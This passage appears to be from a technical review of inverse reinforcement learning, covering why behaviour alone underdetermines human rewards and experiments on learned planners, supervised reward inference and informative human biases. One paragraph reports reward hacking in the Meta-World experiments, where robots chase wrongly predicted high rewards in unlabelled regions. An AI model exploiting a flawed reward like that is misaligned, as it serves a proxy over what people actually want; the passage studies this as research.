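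A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of the planner would have to include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so the policy alone can't determine which explanation is sensible. They present this part as a conjecture.

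The conjecture could be false. If people's brains contain something like goals and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour may already describe them, but the sensible explanation would then only be about as short as the absurd ones. One absurd explanation would be particularly hard to rule out because it is a mirror image of the truth. Suppose the café is worth −10, the puddle is worth +3, and the person always picks the action with the *lowest* total. The two routes now have values of −7.29 and −6, so the person takes the dry one, as before. This program is the same length as the true one, since it only replaces "highest" with "lowest" and changes the sign of each reward. A robot acting on this explanation would push the person into the puddle and keep them away from the café.

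Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations still rank among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not the mirror image, or mixtures that use one of the three in some states and another elsewhere.

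A poker example in the same paper illustrates how seeing a person's reasoning could help identify what they want. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both. Someone who could observe her reasoning might see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if they already knew what each part of it represented.

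Yet people routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that don't come from observation. They hope a robot that starts with a few of these could learn the rest from data.

### Which assumptions to add

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few are enough. Both of their methods assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, as they acknowledge, since people may have separate rules of thumb for different kinds of task. It also fails to exclude the mirror image, because a person could choose the worst action under −R on every map. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of these assumptions:

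- The person is close to optimal. A person who always chooses the worst action is as far from optimal as possible.
- The robot knows the person's reward function on some of the tasks. If it knows that the person values the café and sees them walk there, it can tell that they aren't choosing the worst action.

Even if the robot knows the person's rewards on some tasks, the person could still plan sensibly on those tasks and perversely on all the others. The robot rules this out because it favours simple planners and assumes the person uses the same one for every task. So Occam's razor does help once the robot has some other evidence about how the person plans.

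In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice" but useful for building intuition. In *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, the slides for a talk about the study, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also explain how learning the planner could help a robot. If it treats every mistake as noise, it can't do better than the person it learns from, because it doesn't know how they went wrong. For example, if someone walks through the puddle because they didn't plan far enough ahead to notice the detour, the robot may conclude that they hardly mind puddles and lead them through the next one too.

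### A planner that learns from examples

To learn a planner, the robot needs a model that can represent many ways of planning and that it can adjust gradually to fit the data. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network built around a standard planning procedure.

Value iteration starts by giving every square a value of zero. In each round, it recalculates the value of every square from the rewards and the previous values of its neighbours, using the Bellman equation. On the café grid, information about the reward spreads outwards from the café:

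| Round | Top right | Top middle | Top left | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

After three rounds, the only known route from the start to the café goes through the puddle and has a value of 6. The dry route takes four steps, so it appears only in the fourth round. A person who plans three steps ahead would walk through the puddle even though they dislike it.

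The network performs ten such rounds. In each round, it applies the same small set of weights to every square and its neighbours, then takes the highest value over the possible actions. The designer sets these weights to match the real transition probabilities in ordinary value iteration, but the network learns them during training, so they can come to represent, for example, a person who overestimates the chance of slipping.

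The network is differentiable, so the robot can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted policy. It can therefore adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both to fit the person's behaviour.

With known rewards, the method (Algorithm 1 in the paper) has two steps:

1. On the tasks with known rewards, adjust the planner until its policies match the person's.
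2. On the other tasks, keep this planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the policies match.

Without known rewards, the robot relies on the person being close to optimal (Algorithm 2):

1. Generate random maps and reward functions, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network to imitate these optimal policies.
3. Use this planner to make a first guess at the person's rewards on every task.
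4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together, starting from there, until the policies match the person's.

The assumption of near-optimality affects only the starting point. The last step doesn't penalise the planner for moving away from optimal planning, but training changes the weights gradually, and they tend to stay near where they started.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that had non-zero rewards, some of them negative. Each move had a chance of sending the person sideways. They simulated six kinds of people:

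- The optimal person plans perfectly.
- The myopic person looks only a few steps ahead and may never notice the best reward.
- The naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter takes a longer, riskier route to avoid the smaller reward.
- The overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to dangerous squares.
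- The underconfident person overestimates it and makes unnecessary detours.

Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions Boltzmann-rationally according to its biased values, making twelve simulated people in total. The robot received 8,000 demonstrations from each. Each demonstration was a complete policy for one map, showing what the person would do from every square, so it gave far more information than watching the person cross the map once. The method with known rewards used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred rewards on the other 1,000. The method without known rewards had to infer rewards on all 8,000, but also trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies.

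To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues calculated the best policy for it and measured how much true reward this policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They compared the learned planners with networks trained to imitate only optimal or only Boltzmann-rational people, and with an exact planner that used a smoothed form of value iteration instead of a network. The last two columns below average their results over the people without and with noise:

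| Robot's planner | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Network, learned from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

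Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming either fixed model, but most of this benefit came from learning whether the person was noisy. A designer who knew only whether each person was noisy could use the Boltzmann model for the noisy people and the optimal model for the rest. The table implies that this would average 85.7%, just below the 86.4% of the planner that learned from an optimal start.

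Known rewards raised the average to 89.5%, but the further gain came entirely from two of the twelve people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With them, the robot earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann model. For the other ten, the planner learned from known rewards averaged 87.7%, almost the same as the 87.6% that choosing the right fixed model for each person would have averaged. This is good evidence that a robot can learn some biases from data, but not that learning helps with biases in general.

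Known rewards did not always help more than initially assuming that the person plans optimally. With the noisy overconfident person, the method that used known rewards scored 79.2%, while the one that started from the optimality assumption scored 86.3%. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption was useful because most of their simulated people were close to optimal. A robot could use both the assumption and known rewards, but none of the methods they report did.

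The scoring may also understate the benefits of learning. In these grids, a robot can earn nearly the maximum if it finds the best square, goes there and stays. Shah and colleagues think this is why the optimal model did so well with people whose actions had no noise, since they often reached that square despite their biases. A task that required the robot to trade off several rewards would penalise errors in the rest of the reward function more heavily.

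### The price of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. They base this on the results for the person who plans optimally, where the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward and the planner learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. They report 86.2% for the method with an optimal start, but their full results show that this number belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. The method as they define it adjusts both together and scored 88.5%, a difference that doesn't affect their argument.

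The full results are less favourable to the exact planner than this comparison suggests. It did better than every network with all six people who had no noise, including the biased ones:

| Person | Exact planner, without noise | Exact planner, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated | 96.7% | 48.0% |
| Myopic | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 8.7% |
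| Underconfident | 98.9% | 92.1% |

It earned less than half of the maximum for four of the six noisy people. Its average over all twelve people, 71.9%, is well below the averages of both learned planners. So the conclusion holds only for people whose actions have no noise, unlike those of real people.

The network that assumed optimality also failed with the same noisy people, scoring 8.5% and 7.0% where the exact planner scored 8.7%. This suggests that the assumption of optimality caused the collapse, rather than exact planning. The study doesn't include the most useful comparison, an exact planner adjusted to each person's level of noise. If such a planner had stayed accurate with noisy people, the conclusion would have much stronger support. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground, in which robots combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

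### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

The network with a random start had neither known rewards nor a reason to expect near-optimal behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applied to it in full. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method could predict a person's moves after they rearranged the walls and kept the rewards the same. These are the results for the optimal person:

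| Robot's planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learned from a random start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network that learned from a random start predicted behaviour best for all twelve people, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner predicted worst for all of them, with accuracy only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five actions. Several moves are often equally good on these grids, which makes prediction harder for every method but doesn't explain why the exact planner did so much worse than the others.

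Learning a planner and a reward function together can produce reward values that only that planner can use correctly. The values only have to let the planner predict what the person will do, so they need not match how much the person wants each square. An ordinary planner that treats them as rewards goes to the wrong places. The learned values were not simply the true reward R with its sign flipped, since a robot that pursued −R would seek out the penalties and lose a lot of reward, whereas the robot earned roughly none.

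The result is a much more extreme version of Milli and Dragan's finding that a model can predict people better but infer their rewards worse. The randomly initialized network would easily pass a test that only checked its predictions on new maps.

### Learning the inverse directly

The known-rewards method learns a planner, a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, then uses it to infer the reward from behaviour on each new task. Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of data for supervised reward inference, but they train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner.

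The network has two parts. An encoder turns a set of recorded trajectories into a list of numbers that summarises the task. A second network takes this summary and any state, and predicts the reward of that state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards:

average of [predicted reward(s, trajectories) − R(s)]²

The states with known rewards can be ones the person never visited. This matters because the robot will later plan with the predicted rewards and may go where the person never went.

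Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data, the network's predictions approach the average true reward given the observed behaviour, and that a robot acting on this average earns the highest possible expected reward. Suppose one in ten of the people in the training data who pushed the cart twice wanted it at 2 and had a false belief about the pushes, while the rest wanted it at 4. Reaching the target is worth 1. After seeing two pushes, the trained network predicts a reward of 0.1 at 2 and 0.9 at 4, so the robot takes the cart to 4. This is the best policy for the whole group, but it is wrong for the woman who wanted 2.

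The proof requires that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the robot might go. It also doesn't apply to new people who differ from those in the training data. If most people in the training data were beginners who held the false belief, the network would still predict 4 for new people who didn't hold it.

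### Gestures and mirrored goals

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The easier task was to reach a particular point, and the harder one was to pick up an object and carry it there. The network usually trained on 12.8 million labelled states, 10,000 from each of 1,280 tasks. Scores were averaged over the whole attempt, with 1 for being at the goal and 0 for being as far from it as at the start.

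The simulated demonstrators were often very bad at the task. Some moved at random most of the time, and others moved towards a systematically wrong point, such as the goal's mirror image on the other side of the workspace. The most difficult kind started from a random position and drew a circle around the mirrored goal. On the pick-up task, some demonstrators only gestured by reaching towards the goal without touching the object.

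| Task and demonstrations | Inferred rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, circles around the mirrored goal | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Picking up, circles around the mirrored goal | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Picking up, gestures | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Standard imitation methods scored zero or less in all three cases. The comparison is loose, because these methods assume reasonably good demonstrations and had no labelled tasks to learn from. Schwarzer and colleagues included them to show how badly such methods fail when demonstrations are poor.

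The mirrored goals are a physical version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. An observer who sees only behaviour can't distinguish someone who always reaches for the wrong side from a competent person with the opposite goal. With labels, the network learns to reverse the direction.

Some errors make it impossible for any method to infer what a person wants. If everyone reached for the centre of the workspace whatever their goal, the demonstrations would contain no information about that goal, like the behaviour of the planner that ignores its reward. In the experiments, the method did best when the error was systematic but reversible, with each goal leading to different behaviour. It did worse with random errors, which destroy some of the information.

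The amount of training data mattered most on the pick-up task. With 80 training tasks, increasing the labels per task from 100 to 10,000 raised the robot's score from 0.02 to 0.50 on pick-up and from 0.50 to 0.81 on reaching. Many of the failures came from reward hacking, in which the robot exploits flaws in the predicted reward. If the labelled states left out part of the workspace, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot went to collect them. On the pick-up task, the network at first fitted the large reward for success at the expense of the small rewards for grasping, so robots often failed to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues had to change the mix of training examples over time to correct this.

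Robots needed fewer examples when they were trained to infer something simpler than a reward function. With 80 training tasks, a network that predicted the goal's position scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on picking up. A small error in a predicted position puts the object slightly off target, while one in a reward function can change which behaviour is best. This approach works only if the designer already knows that what the person wants can be described as a position, and many everyday wants, such as a tidy kitchen, cannot be.

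### The grid test again

Schwarzer and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' test on the 14 × 14 grids, with 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for inferring rewards. Their network converted a map of the person's policy directly into a map of rewards. Across 30 trials, it came close to the maximum and did at least as well as the known-rewards method with all twelve people.

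They suggest that it succeeded because it avoided both steps that made the earlier method inaccurate, fitting an imperfect planner and then running it backwards. It may also have helped that the new network trained on thousands of reward maps with exactly seven non-zero squares, so it could learn what a typical map looks like, whereas the earlier method allowed any square to have any reward. This advantage is fair when new tasks resemble the old ones, but it would probably shrink if people wanted something unusual.

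The network also received the exact probability of every action in each square, which is more information than a robot would get from watching a real person. When people act noisily, these probabilities show how much better one action is than another. The robot would see one action at a time and would have to estimate the probabilities from many visits to the same place.

Neither study used demonstrations from real people. The methods that learned a bias were trained on the same kind of person whose rewards they then inferred. When a network is trained on one kind of person, its performance can vary widely across other kinds. In Shah and colleagues' test, the network trained on optimal people scored 88.0% with the underconfident person but 7.0% with the noisy overconfident one. The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn an unfamiliar bias from thousands of examples of that bias,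 but they give little reason to trust it with a person whose biases were missing from the training data.

### Where the labels come from

Supervised reward inference is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the proof concerns a robot that has only behaviour to learn from, and here the robot also has reward labels. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, so the labels were correct. To label real people's behaviour, someone would have to find out what those people wanted.

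Experimenters can assign the goals, as in the studies with the coloured tiles and the lander. This works if people adopt the assigned goal fully and have no others. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to take the cart to 4 as practice, and they stop at 2 because pushing is tiring. The assigned goal gives no value to rest, so the robot has to treat the early stop as a planning error. Later, when the same person stops early because they are tired, the robot will treat that as an error too and keep pushing the cart.

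Asking people what they wanted relies instead on their answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Schwarzer and colleagues mention ratings, comparisons and facial expressions as other possible sources of labels, but leave them for future work. A robot would need some model of the human to interpret each of these, although a simple comparison of two outcomes may be much easier to interpret than a clumsy attempt at a task.

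More behavioural data can't reveal systematic errors in the labels. If someone reversed the sign of every label, the network would fit the training data just as well and learn to infer the opposite of what each new person wanted. The labels therefore serve as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. They are most trustworthy on simple tasks with clear goals, where people also make the fewest mistakes. Using them to interpret behaviour on harder tasks means assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes there as on simple ones.

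## Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, if the bias is known

In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that some of a person's biases help a robot infer their reward, as long as its model of the person includes them, although researchers usually treat biases as an obstacle. One of their examples is a driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The robot is trying to infer how much the driver cares about keeping up their speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the two cars whether they care about speed a little or a lot, so the robot learns nothing from watching. A short-sighted driver merges only if they don't care much about speed. If they care a lot, they start to overtake the front car on the right, which takes them off the road, so the robot can tell the two kinds of short-sighted driver apart.

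### Eight changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases or check what that person really wants. Each simulated person plans by value iteration, using the Bellman equation in this form:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of a state and P gives the transition probabilities. The researchers created each bias by changing one part of the equation, with a parameter to set its strength:

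| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Noise (Boltzmann rationality) | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The person exaggerates how likely the most probable outcome is |
| Optimism or pessimism | The person exaggerates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Loss aversion ("prospect bias") | Large rewards count for less than their full size, and losses get a different weight from gains |
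| Attention to peaks ("extremal") | The person cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness, by discounting | γ is too low |
| Short-sightedness, by a limited horizon | The person plans only h steps ahead |
| Short-sightedness, by hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over the near future and slowly after that |

For the illusion of control, the person raises every transition probability to the power n and rescales the results to sum to one:

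believed P(s′) = P(s′)ⁿ / Σ P(s″)ⁿ

If a step on ice succeeds with probability 0.9, a person with n = 2 thinks it succeeds 99% of the time. A person with n below 1 underestimates the chance of success, and at n = 0.1 thinks it is only 55%.

An optimist instead weights each outcome by how good it is:

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′) · exp(ω · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)])

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth a point more than the other. A person with ω = 1 believes the better outcome has a 73% chance. A negative ω makes the person a pessimist, and at ω = 0 they are rational.

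### Measuring what behaviour reveals

Chan and colleagues scored the robot by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true reward function. The log loss is 0 if the robot is certain of the truth, 0.69 if it gives the truth a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives it one in a hundred. A robot that is confident in a false reward function therefore scores far worse than one that is unsure. With four equally likely reward functions, a robot that has learned nothing has a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

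If the robot has the correct model of the person, its average log loss also measures how informative the person's behaviour is. Write θ for the reward function and H(θ) for its entropy, which is the average log loss of a robot that keeps a correct prior. The mutual information between the reward function and the behaviour is the amount by which seeing the behaviour lowers this loss:

I(θ; behaviour) = H(θ) − H(θ | behaviour)

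The last term is the average log loss of a robot that has seen the behaviour and updated correctly. No other way of interpreting the behaviour gives a lower average loss, so mutual information measures how much a robot could learn from the behaviour, separately from how well a particular robot uses it. Earlier experiments often mixed the two together. Mutual information is never negative, but a robot with the wrong model can still end up with a higher log loss than it started with.

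### Random problems and a frozen lake

In the main experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of two possible next states. Three states could carry rewards, with four possible values each, which gave 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. A uniform guess over these has a log loss of 4.16. The robot was given the type and strength of the person's bias, and used exact Bayesian inference to update its estimate of the reward after observing 3, 15 or 30 steps.

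Many bias settings, especially extreme ones, made behaviour less informative than a rational person's. But every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative. The advantage grew with longer demonstrations. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with β = 10.

An n of 0.1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, since this person thinks their choice of action hardly affects which of the possible outcomes occurs. The most informative optimist is also extreme, and would be 96% sure of getting the better of two equally likely outcomes that differ by one point. All the biases except loss aversion were significantly more informative than rationality (p < 0.001), but the test used the most informative setting of each bias. It therefore shows that some biased people are more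 informative than a rational person, but not that a typical biased person is.

Results were similar on a 5 × 5 grid representing a frozen lake, with a hole that costs 10 points and two squares worth between 0 and 4 points each. Each step goes sideways with probability 0.2. The policies show where the extra information comes from:

- A rational person takes a detour around the hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth anything.
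- Next to the hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks falling in and heads straight for the larger one.
- A rational person behaves the same way whether both rewards are 1 or both are 4. A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger.

In each case, the rational person's best action is the same under both reward functions, while the biased person's behaviour changes.

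### The driver who cannot see far ahead

Chan and colleagues then turned to the merging task, which has continuous positions and speeds. The driver repeatedly planned a few steps ahead and carried out only the first. The four possible reward functions differed only in the penalty for departing from the target speed. The robot knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
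|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged under all four reward functions, so the robot learned almost nothing. With a horizon of three or five, the driver overtook when the speed penalty was high enough. The log losses are consistent with the driver overtaking under more of the reward functions at a horizon of three than at five. If a driver with a horizon of three overtakes under two reward functions and merges under the other two, either behaviour leaves two candidates, for a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If a driver with a horizon of five overtakes under only one, overtaking identifies the reward function exactly and merging leaves three candidates, for an average log loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.824.

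The researchers also tried an algorithm that returns a single best-fitting reward function instead of a set of probabilities. They measured how closely the function's weights matched the direction of the true weights (cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect) and how well a car would drive using the function. The best possible driving scores 1, and driving straight at constant speed scores 0.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Similarity to the true weights | Driving score |
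|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The inferred weights were much less accurate with the far-sighted driver, but the resulting driving was only a little worse. The best driving didn't come from the most accurate weights. This comparison used a single true reward function, and the algorithm started its search from the true weights to avoid getting stuck on a poor answer. A robot that had to start from a guess might do worse with every driver.

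### Two propositions

In their first proposition, Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of states, there is a task in which a rational person's policy gives no information about the reward function but a biased deterministic planner's policy identifies it completely. In the proof, one action always earns θ points, where θ is a positive whole number, and every other action earns nothing. A rational person takes the rewarding action whatever θ is, while the biased planner follows a different policy for each θ. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies, enough to distinguish the values of θ from 1 to 8.

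Nobody behaves like this planner, and the researchers call it contrived. Their second proposition therefore concerns Boltzmann rationality. There are tasks with one state, two actions and any number of possible reward functions in which a rational person's policy reveals nothing and a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals everything. One action earns θ and the other earns 0, so the person takes the better action with probability

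P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

With β = 1, this is 73% for θ = 1, 88% for θ = 2 and 95% for θ = 3. Each θ gives a different probability, so a robot that knows the probability and β can calculate θ.

The robot has to know β, because a person with θ = 1 and β = 2 also takes the better action 88% of the time. It also has to know the probability exactly, but it can only estimate this by watching a real person. With β = 1, a person makes a mistake about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10. A robot would need many thousands of observations to tell these two values of θ apart.

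Chan and colleagues argue that the robot needs to know θ even when the best action is always the same, because copying a rational person fails when circumstances change. Suppose the sure reward disappears, and the only way to earn θ is a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1 point. The gamble is worth (2θ − 5)/7 on average, so the robot should take it if θ is 3 but not if θ is 2. The robot can't tell which is true from having watched a rational person who always took the sure reward.

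People who are still learning can also reveal more than experienced ones, as in Giles and Chan's apples and bananas example. In another of their tasks, four reward functions led to identical Boltzmann-rational behaviour, but a robot that watched a learner with β = 5 became almost certain of the right one. On their 5 × 5 grid, learners could be more informative than experienced people when both had β = 2, but less so when both had β = 10.

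### Worse than not looking

All these gains require the robot to know the person's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested a robot that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This wrong model raised the log loss by far more than the difference between any two biases. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) summarises the study as a contrast between noisy rationality and systematic bias, but noise was also one of the informative biases, and the harm came from assuming noise when the person had a different bias.

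On the frozen lake, a person who plans at most four steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the further reward can't be much larger.

The grid with the café and the puddle shows how this can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose the robot thinks the puddle is equally likely to cost 0 or 3 points. A person who plans only three steps ahead misses the dry route and walks through the puddle in either case. A robot that knows this keeps its prior and has a log loss of 0.69. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes the wet feet as evidence that the person doesn't mind puddles:

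| β the robot assumes | Belief in the true cost when it is 3 | Average log loss over both costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.696 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 in 400,000 | 6.45 |

These figures are for a single trip, and more trips would make the robot more confident still.

The damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality depends on how heavily the robot relies on that model. At β = 0 the robot ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior, so a robot that used the best β for each kind of person would never do worse than the prior on average. Chan and colleagues used β = 10 throughout, so their result is strong evidence against confidently assuming Boltzmann rationality, but weaker evidence against assuming it with a lower β.

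Whether inference does worse than the prior also depends on the measure. Giles and Chan's robot did slightly better than its prior even with the wrong model of a learner. This doesn't conflict with the finding that inference can be worse than the prior, because they averaged the probabilities rather than their logarithms. On the café grid, every robot in the table gives the true cost an average probability of 50%, because it gains as much when the cost is 0 as it loses when the cost is 3, so only the log loss shows that the most confident robot is sometimes badly wrong.

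### A roughly right model

A robot does not need a perfect model to avoid most of this harm. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume the right type of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Its inferences were also significantly better than with the Boltzmann model when it confused two types of short-sightedness, assuming a low γ for a person who planned a limited number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

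On the café grid, the person plans three steps ahead. A robot that assumes two steps correctly learns nothing from the wet route, but a robot that assumes four expects the person to notice the detour, and is misled again. One-step errors in opposite directions can therefore have very different effects. This is consistent with the guarantee Dragan described, that better human models lead to better rewards, because the guarantee holds only for certain kinds of behaviour.

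Shah and colleagues had found only a small benefit from learning people's biases, which they attributed to their neural network's inaccurate planning. Chan and colleagues tested exact models to see how much a robot could gain from knowing the biases. Their results set a target for methods that learn biases from data. Chan and colleagues also note that a rough model is enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, but a robot needs a precise one to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

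### When the extra information does not help

The simulated people had one bias each, which the robot was given in advance, whereas real people often have several. Whether a bias is informative also depends on the task. Short-sightedness makes the driver's behaviour more informative, but it makes the walker's behaviour on the café grid less informative. A rational person walks through the puddle if it carries no penalty and around it if the penalty is 3, so one trip reveals the penalty. A trip by someone who plans three steps ahead reveals nothing about it.

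The robot's task was also easier because the sets of possible reward functions were small. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows any reward function and assumes that the robot knows both the person's policy and their bias exactly. It proves that if a person discounts hyperbolically or plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, there are tasks in which the robot still can't work out the best policy for someone with ordinary exponential discounting. Another theorem extends this to nearly all tasks that are certain to end, if the person and the robot give different weights to a reward one step away.

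Suppose a person can have a treat worth 3 points now or walk to a viewpoint. The walk gives either 2 points at once or 4 points one step later, at the top. The person gives half weight to a reward one step away, so the walk is worth 2 to them in both cases and they choose the treat equally often. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.9, should choose the treat in the first case but the walk in the second, where it is worth 3.6. The robot can't tell from the person's choices which case it is in. A person who also had γ = 0.9 would have behaved differently in the two cases.

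A short-sighted person can thus tell the robot a lot about the reward function, but not everything it needs to plan further ahead than they do. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem because their robot had only a few reward functions to choose from. If all of them gave the walk itself zero reward, the robot could work out the value of the viewpoint from the person's choices.

Watching people with different biases could also resolve the ambiguity. If the half-weight person values the walk at 2 and someone with the same wants but γ = 0.9 values it at 3.6, the only rewards that fit both are nothing on the way and 4 at the top. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, cite proofs that, under suitable conditions, two people who share a reward function but have different known discount factors reveal that function up to an added constant.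 They show that if the robot has the discount factors wrong, either no reward function fits or exactly one does, which may be false. In their tests with more than two people, only a narrow range of discount factors fitted, so the robot could often work those out too. All of this assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is reasonable for experts doing one job but not for people in general.

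### Training people to be short-sighted

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task, but their own results give reasons for caution. The driver whose bias is informative goes off the road, so nobody should give such demonstrations outside a simulator. People may also follow the training imperfectly, which would leave the robot with the wrong model again, and in the simulations a wrong model hurt reward inference far more than an informative bias helped it. The designer would also have to know in advance that short-sightedness is informative for the task.

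The closest evidence from real people comes from Hatgis-Kessell and Knox, who trained people to compare short clips of a delivery game in one of two ways. Ten people learned a short-sighted method, which was to add up the rewards within each clip and ignore where it left the vehicle. Another ten learned to judge how far each clip fell short of the best possible decisions. In that game, both groups' choices matched the method they were taught significantly better than an untrained group's choices did. In a new game with new rewards, only the short-sighted training still had a significant effect on people's choices, perhaps because the other method was harder to calculate and tired people out.

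So people can learn to judge short-sightedly and carry the habit to a new task, but this did not reliably improve reward inference. Reward functions learned from the short-sighted judgments led to good behaviour less often than those learned from the untrained group's judgments in the original game, but more often in the new one. The researchers attributed the result in the original game to the ambiguity of short-sighted judgments. The groups were small, and the study used comparisons rather than demonstrations.

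A designer can also get more informative behaviour without making anyone act badly. Ho and colleagues found that people give more informative demonstrations when they are deliberately teaching. Another option is to let the robot choose the starting situation. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have it choose situations where it expects to learn most about the reward from a demonstration. In the merging task, it might look for a gap that a far-sighted driver would take only if they cared little about speed. The researchers have so far tested this only on grids.

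The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead directs people's attention by asking, after some ordinary demonstrations, for more that focus on the aspects of the task the earlier ones left unclear. It assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout but chooses more reliably on the aspects they were asked to focus on, so it uses a different β for each set of demonstrations. The researchers tuned these values on simulated people, and a robot working with real people would still need to know how much its request had changed their behaviour.

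## Being wrong about the options a person had, or how reliably they choose

A robot can understand how a person thinks and plans and still misinterpret what they do. The Boltzmann formula also needs a value for β, the person's reliability, and the set of options they were choosing from, because its denominator sums a term for each option. The robot usually has to guess both.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

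To treat many kinds of feedback as choices, Jeon and colleagues wrote the formula in a general form:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

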